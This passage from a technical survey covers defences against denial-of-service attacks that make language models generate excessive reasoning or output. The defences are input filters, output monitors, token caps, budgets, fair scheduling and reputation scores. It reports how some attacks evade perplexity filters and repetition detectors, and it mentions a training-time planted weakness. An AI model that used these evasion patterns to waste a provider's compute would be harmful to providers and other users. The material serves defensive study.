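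A provider can instead flag a request only when two filters agree. If each filter detects 98% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent, the pair detects 96% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. With 1,000 attacks in a million requests, about 91% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

Requiring an input filter and an output monitor to agree works only when both can detect the same attacks. An input filter for gibberish and an output monitor for loops often detect different ones. If Liu and colleagues had required this, their detection rate would have fallen from 100% to 0% for Engorgio and from 100% to 13.3% for AutoDoS.

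Sending only the prompts flagged by a faster filter to a slower check also amounts to requiring both to agree, because the slower check never receives the attacks that the filter missed.

### Tests on agents and other attacks

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tests all three kinds of guardrail against the same attacks, which reach an agent through messages from an external tool it calls. A perplexity filter scored both the user's request and the tool's first message, and used the higher score. The attack text scored well within the normal range, so the filter was ineffective.

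The other guardrails in that study were a model that monitored its own output and two judges, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which read the whole interaction. Both judges look for harmful content, so they are a poor test of whether reading both the input and the output helps to detect wasted computation.

Li and colleagues found that monitors that cut off repetitive responses had limited benefit against ThinkTrap, an attack that often produces no clear repetition.

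Choosing a threshold is harder for agents because normal tasks vary so much in length. *OTora* (2026) discusses monitors that look for unusual growth in reasoning, repeated tool calls or a lack of progress. A strict threshold limits the damage from an attack but interrupts difficult legitimate tasks, while a loose one lets a slow attack continue. *OTora* argues that such monitors can't distinguish excessive but correct reasoning from normal work. The paper doesn't measure this trade-off, but the output judge's nearly equal rates on puzzles and AIME problems are consistent with the argument.

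A fair comparison also has to measure how much useful reasoning a guardrail interrupts. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) evaluates a monitor called RADAR on both how well it suppresses attacks and how much useful reflection it preserves, so a monitor that cut every trace short would not score well. RADAR tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and the text it has generated, and uses this to sort the reasoning into four states and decide when to intervene.

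## How do guardrails work alongside limits on computation?

A guardrail has to recognise an attack to stop it, and the ones Liu and colleagues tested missed nearly all the fluent puzzles. Limits on computation apply to every request, so they work even when nobody can tell an attack from a hard question. A provider can limit the length of each response, the requests or tokens an account uses over time, or the share of the server one user gets while others are waiting.

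Caps and budgets reduce the number of tokens the model generates, which lowers the provider's costs. Scheduling only sets the order in which requests run. It protects other users from delay, but an attacker can still use any capacity that would otherwise be idle.

### Caps, quotas and token budgets

An output cap and a request quota together limit how many tokens one account can waste. With a cap of 32,768 tokens and a quota of ten requests per minute, an attacker can make the model generate up to 327,680 tokens a minute. Someone who asks ten simple questions with 500-token answers uses 5,000 tokens, but both accounts count as ten requests against the quota.

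A token budget counts the tokens instead. On Qwen3-32B, a budget of 100,000 tokens an hour would cover about eight AIME problems or five of the optimised puzzles. The budget doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt, but it limits the loss from each account. An attacker with twenty accounts could still use twenty times as many tokens.

A response's length is unknown until it ends, so the service can either deduct tokens from a user's budget as the model generates them, or reserve the full output cap at the start and return what the response doesn't use. Reserving is safer against many simultaneous requests, but with this budget and a cap of 32,768 tokens, an honest user could run only three requests at once.

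Some commercial services let customers limit how many tokens a model generates. In their tests, Liu and colleagues set a maximum of 64,000 output tokens on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a separate budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens on the Anthropic and Google models. These limits protect a developer who pays by the token, but they do little for the provider, because an attacker who controls the request can choose the highest value allowed.

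Customers can see these settings but not how the provider schedules requests or whether it monitors the output. The tests described below ran on researchers' own servers or in simulations, so they don't show which defences commercial services use.

### Sharing the server fairly

Many servers handle requests in the order they arrive, so one user with many requests can delay everyone else. A strict request quota prevents this but wastes capacity when the server isn't busy. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter that avoids both problems.

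The scheduler keeps a running total for each user:

total = w_p × prompt tokens + w_q × output tokens

Sheng and colleagues gave prompt tokens a weight of 1 and output tokens a weight of 2 because generating text takes more resources. Whenever the server has room for another request, the scheduler picks one from the waiting user with the lowest weighted token total. It updates the totals after every generated token, so it doesn't need to predict how long a response will be. If a user returns after a pause with a total below the lowest among users already waiting, the scheduler raises it to that level so that users can't save up unused service and use it all at once.

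With these weights, an attack with a 60-token prompt and a 17,000-token response adds 34,060 to the attacker's total. An honest request with a 60-token prompt and a 500-token response adds 1,060. The scheduler could therefore admit about 32 such requests from another user before it admits the attacker's next one.

Sheng and colleagues tested the scheduler on ten minutes of traffic based on records from a public chatbot site, with 27 users and a seven-billion-parameter model. The scheduler processed 779 tokens per second. A quota of five requests per minute cut throughput to 340 because the server rejected requests it had time to handle. A quota of 30 allowed 747 tokens per second but gave light users little protection from heavy ones.

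The scheduler has a weakness that matters for excessive-reasoning attacks, which is that it never interrupts a response once it has started. An attacker who fills the server while it is quiet can hold that space until the responses end. Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting unfairness. For any two users who both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in service is at most

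2 × max(w_p × longest prompt, w_q × M)

where M is the largest number of tokens the running requests can hold in memory together. In their main tests M was 10,000, which gives a limit of 40,000 weighted tokens, or 20,000 output tokens. The limit doesn't grow with time, but it does grow with the server's memory.

Token totals also underestimate the work that long responses require. *Equinox* (2025), which proposes another scheduler, argues that a token count can't measure fairness by itself. Measurements by Sheng and colleagues support this. They timed their seven-billion-parameter model and fitted a formula for the work each request takes, which includes the square of the output length. By that formula, if every prompt has 60 tokens, one response of 1,000 tokens takes about 4.5 times as much work as ten responses of 100 tokens combined. The scheduler can use such a formula in place of the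 weighted total.

### Testing a repetition detector against scheduling

Li and colleagues tested a detector and a scheduler against their own attack, ThinkTrap. They ran a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight Huawei Ascend 910B processors with 64 GB of memory each. The server normally handled requests in order of arrival, and the attacker sent ten prompts per minute.

The detector looked for repeated four-grams in a sliding window and stopped responses that repeated too much. The scheduler gave each request a fixed quantum of 1,024 tokens per turn. A request that used up its quantum went to the back of the queue, and the server stored its intermediate results so it could continue later.

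Li and colleagues attribute the scheduler to Sheng and colleagues, but they add the quantum. The quantum removes the weakness described above, because a response can no longer hold its place until it ends.

The detector delayed the collapse only slightly. The server withstood dozens of attack prompts, or a few minutes of attack at ten prompts per minute. Li and colleagues explain that the responses repeated ideas with some variation in wording, so four-grams often didn't match. The detector also lowered throughput from the start, before the attack had much effect, because it had to inspect every response.

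Counting four-grams takes far less computation than generating a token, so that slowdown may come from how the researchers connected the detector to the server. A provider could probably reduce it by running the detector on a separate processor and checking only once every few hundred tokens.

The scheduler kept the service running when a single user attacked, but it delayed legitimate requests with long responses. An AIME problem that takes 12,662 tokens needs 13 turns, so it goes back to the queue 12 times. Li and colleagues report that mathematical problem solving and planning tasks for robots were frequently interrupted, but they give no figures for the delay.

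Several attackers at once can still overload the scheduler. If 50 attack requests are waiting ahead of an honest one, the server may generate up to 51,200 tokens before it reaches the honest request. Keeping one queue per user would help if all 50 attack requests came from one account, but not if each came from a different account.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens after 1,024 tokens. According to its description of the method, the request returns to the queue, but according to its discussion of the results, the server ends the request and releases its resources. If the server did end requests, the test measured a 1,024-token output cap, and long answers to legitimate requests were cut off instead of delayed. The reported interruptions and rescheduling fit better with requests returning to the queue.

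### How low does an output cap have to be?

Li and colleagues separately tested output caps without a detector or fair scheduling. They sent 100 attack prompts, at ten per minute, to a much weaker server running an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

| Output cap | Effect of the attack | Most tokens the attacker can request per second |
|---|---|---|
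| 128 tokens | Speed stayed stable | 21 |
| 256 tokens | Service slowed significantly | 43 |
| 1,024 tokens | Almost as bad as with the highest cap | 171 |
| 32,768 tokens | Memory ran out after about 80 prompts | 5,461 |

Li and colleagues conclude that only an impractically low cap would stop the attack. The last column, the cap multiplied by the request rate, suggests that this depends on the server. A cap works if the attacker's maximum load fits within the server's spare capacity. Li and colleagues' server could apparently keep up with 21 tokens per second but not with 43. Sheng and colleagues' single-processor server handled 779 tokens per second, including prompts, so an attack limited to 171 would use roughly a fifth of its capacity.

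How much a long response delays other users also depends on the serving software. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that long responses barely delay other users on a server with continuous batching. Such a server generates the next token for many requests together, and when one request finishes, a waiting request immediately takes its place. A long response occupies one place while short requests pass through the others.

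Wang and colleagues tested this with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that handled 16 requests at a time. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were attacks, honest users waited about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because the attack responses competed for the same memory bandwidth.

This protection lasts only while the server has free memory and isn't close to full use. As long responses fill that memory, new requests have to wait, and if the first one in the queue is too large to fit, smaller ones behind it may wait too. Memory also ran out in the cap test by Li and colleagues. A provider should therefore monitor free memory as well as speed. A lower output cap also helps because it limits the memory each response can take.

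Continuous batching doesn't reduce the provider's bill. The model still generates every token of the attack, whether or not anyone else notices a delay.

### How much computation do attackers take?

Liu and colleagues simulated a server under four output caps, sending it a mixture of honest requests and attacks. The honest requests came from 100 short factual questions in SimpleQA, and the attacks from ten optimised puzzles. The table shows the results when 10% of requests were attacks. The last column is calculated from the attackers' share of the time.

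| Output cap | Attackers' share of computing time | Honest requests per minute, without and with attacks | Time per attack, compared with an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 9.65 and 6.90 | 3.4 times |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 8.69 and 5.73 | 6.8 times |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 7.89 and 4.36 | 12 times |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 8.52 and 4.28 | 16 times |

If a is the share of requests that are attacks and t is the time an attack takes relative to an honest request, then

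attackers' share = a × t / (a × t + 1 − a)

Lowering the cap reduces t but doesn't bring it down to 1. Even with the lowest cap, attackers' share of computing time was nearly three times their share of requests. That cap would also cut off many answers to honest users' hard questions, such as AIME problems.

The simulation leaves out much of what happens on a real server. It handled one request at a time, in order of arrival, with each request using all eight processors. On a real server with continuous batching, honest requests could pass the long ones, so the fall in honest requests per minute would probably be smaller. The attackers' share of computing time depends less on the order of requests.

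The honest traffic was also unusually easy. If a tenth of the honest requests resembled AIME problems instead, the average honest request would be about 1.8 times as long, based on the token counts for Qwen3-32B, and the attackers' share at the highest cap would fall from 64% to about 50%.

Results for small numbers of attacks are less reliable. With the highest cap, attackers took 20.7% of the time when they sent 1% of the requests. But that 1% was a single puzzle out of 100 requests. By the formula, it took about 26 times as long as an honest request, while the ten puzzles averaged 16 times as long.

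The figures don't quite fit the server as described either. If a server is always busy and handles one request at a time, honest throughput should fall by about the share of time that attacks take. With the lowest cap, the two numbers nearly match (28.5% and 27.4%). With the highest, throughput fell by 49.8% although attacks took 64.3% of the time. The attacks may have replaced some unusually long honest requests, or the server may have had idle time. The paper describes the server as a single unit in one place and as a pool of eight workers in another, so idle time is possible.

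### What does a monitor save under a high cap?

A monitor that stops flagged responses early lets a provider keep a high cap for everyone else. If attacks run to the cap, the share of their tokens it saves is

saving = d × (1 − s / L)

where d is the detection rate, s is the number of tokens generated before the monitor stops the response, and L is the output cap. For a stop at 2,000 tokens and a cap of 32,768, the part in brackets is about 0.94. The output judge in the test by Liu and colleagues flagged 1.3% of the optimised puzzles, so the saving would be about 1%. At a detection rate of 97%, it would be about 91%.

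Xia and colleagues measured the 97% detection rate on responses stuck in repetition, so the two results describe different attacks as well as different monitors. Their detector also starts only after 4,000 tokens. Stopping a response at that point would still save about 85%, so a delay of 2,000 tokens matters far less than the detection rate.

The next table compares the average tokens generated per attack under two caps, again assuming that every undetected attack reaches the cap.

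| Detection rate | Cap of 32,768 | Cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| 1.3% | about 32,370 | about 4,070 |
| 97% | about 2,920 | about 2,060 |

A good monitor with the high cap wastes less computation than a poor monitor with the low cap, and it allows long answers to legitimate requests. When a monitor rarely detects an attack, nearly all the saving comes from the cap. A provider can therefore rely on a monitor to stop loops, but needs caps and budgets to limit the computation spent on fluent puzzles. On Qwen3-32B, the average response to an optimised puzzle was much shorter than the higher cap, so a low cap would save somewhat less than the table implies.

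### Which checks should come first?

A provider can keep the added work small by running cheap checks on every request and expensive ones only on long responses.

| Stage | Check | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| When a request arrives | Request quota, remaining token budget and prompt length | Counting |
| Before generation | Perplexity or a small gibberish classifier | One pass over the prompt |
| Throughout generation | Fair scheduling and the token budget | Counting |
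| Every few hundred tokens | Repetition rule | Comparing recent tokens |
| Once a response passes, say, 4,000 tokens | LLM judge that compares the reasoning with the question | One pass of a second model over the text so far |
| After the response | Patterns across accounts and retrieved documents | Analysis of stored records |

If responses average 1,500 tokens and 5% of them exceed 4,000, a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads only the first 4,000 tokens of those longer responses adds about 3% to the computation needed to generate responses with a 32-billion-parameter model. Reading every response in full would add about 22%.

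Checks that take little compute should be able to stop or restrict a request but not exempt it from later checks, which detect different signs. The repetition rule and the judge should also cover requests from trusted accounts, since honest users' prompts cause loops too.

The service can vary the order with demand. When the server has spare capacity, a long response doesn't delay other users, so the service can let uncertain cases continue if it accepts the expense. When memory is nearly full, the service can call the judge sooner or temporarily lower the caps.

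### What should happen after an alarm?

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is, whether the service has already generated text, and whether the user is likely to be honest.

| Action | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Clear gibberish, before generation | An honest user with unusual text gets no answer |
| Stop the response | A long loop that the user has already seen | The user gets an incomplete answer |
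| Resample | A loop in text the service hasn't released | The new attempt may loop as well |
| Force an answer | A loop or aimless reasoning in a hidden trace | The answer may be worse |
| Shrink the budget | Weak evidence, or repeated flags on one account | Honest long tasks may not finish |

Resampling needs its own limit. If a monitor stops a response at 2,000 tokens and the service tries three more times, a prompt that always loops will use 8,000 tokens. The output cap should apply to the total across all attempts. One retry is often enough, because a loop caused by an unlucky choice of tokens may not recur, while one caused by a gibberish prompt probably will.

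If a service forces an answer within a fixed number of tokens, as Xie and colleagues did, it can calculate in advance the most it can lose on each request. For example, stopping the reasoning at 4,000 tokens and allowing 1,000 for the answer keeps the request within 5,000.

Shrinking the budget avoids an all-or-nothing decision. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for each user. After every request, the system compares the running time, memory use, processor use and token counts with those of past honest requests, then adjusts the user's reputation score. A request within the normal range raises the score, a slightly unusual one lowers it a little, and one that clearly looks like an attack lowers it in proportion to the resources it used. Users with low scores wait longer in the queue.

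The score also sets a soft limit on the user's next response:

limit = minimum + (score / initial score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the average response length. If honest responses average 1,000 tokens and the maximum limit is 32,768, a user with the initial score gets the full 32,768 tokens, a user with half that score gets 17,384, and a user with a score of zero gets 2,000. When a response reaches its limit, the software raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token rather than cutting the response off immediately. Repetition raises that probability further.

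Zhang and colleagues tested the system on six open models, none of them a reasoning model, and report that it increased users' access to the service by up to 500% during attacks. The attacks were AutoDoS, GCG-DoS and P-DoS, which plants a weakness during training, so the result doesn't show how well the system handles fluent puzzles. Because the system measures the resources a request uses, it might handle such puzzles better than a text filter, but it might also penalise people who often ask hard questions.

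The system can measure how much computation a request uses only after the response has ended. The first attack from a new account therefore gets the full limit, and an attacker can get the full limit again by opening another account. A provider could give new accounts a lower score that rises with normal use, but new customers with long tasks would then have to wait for the full limit.
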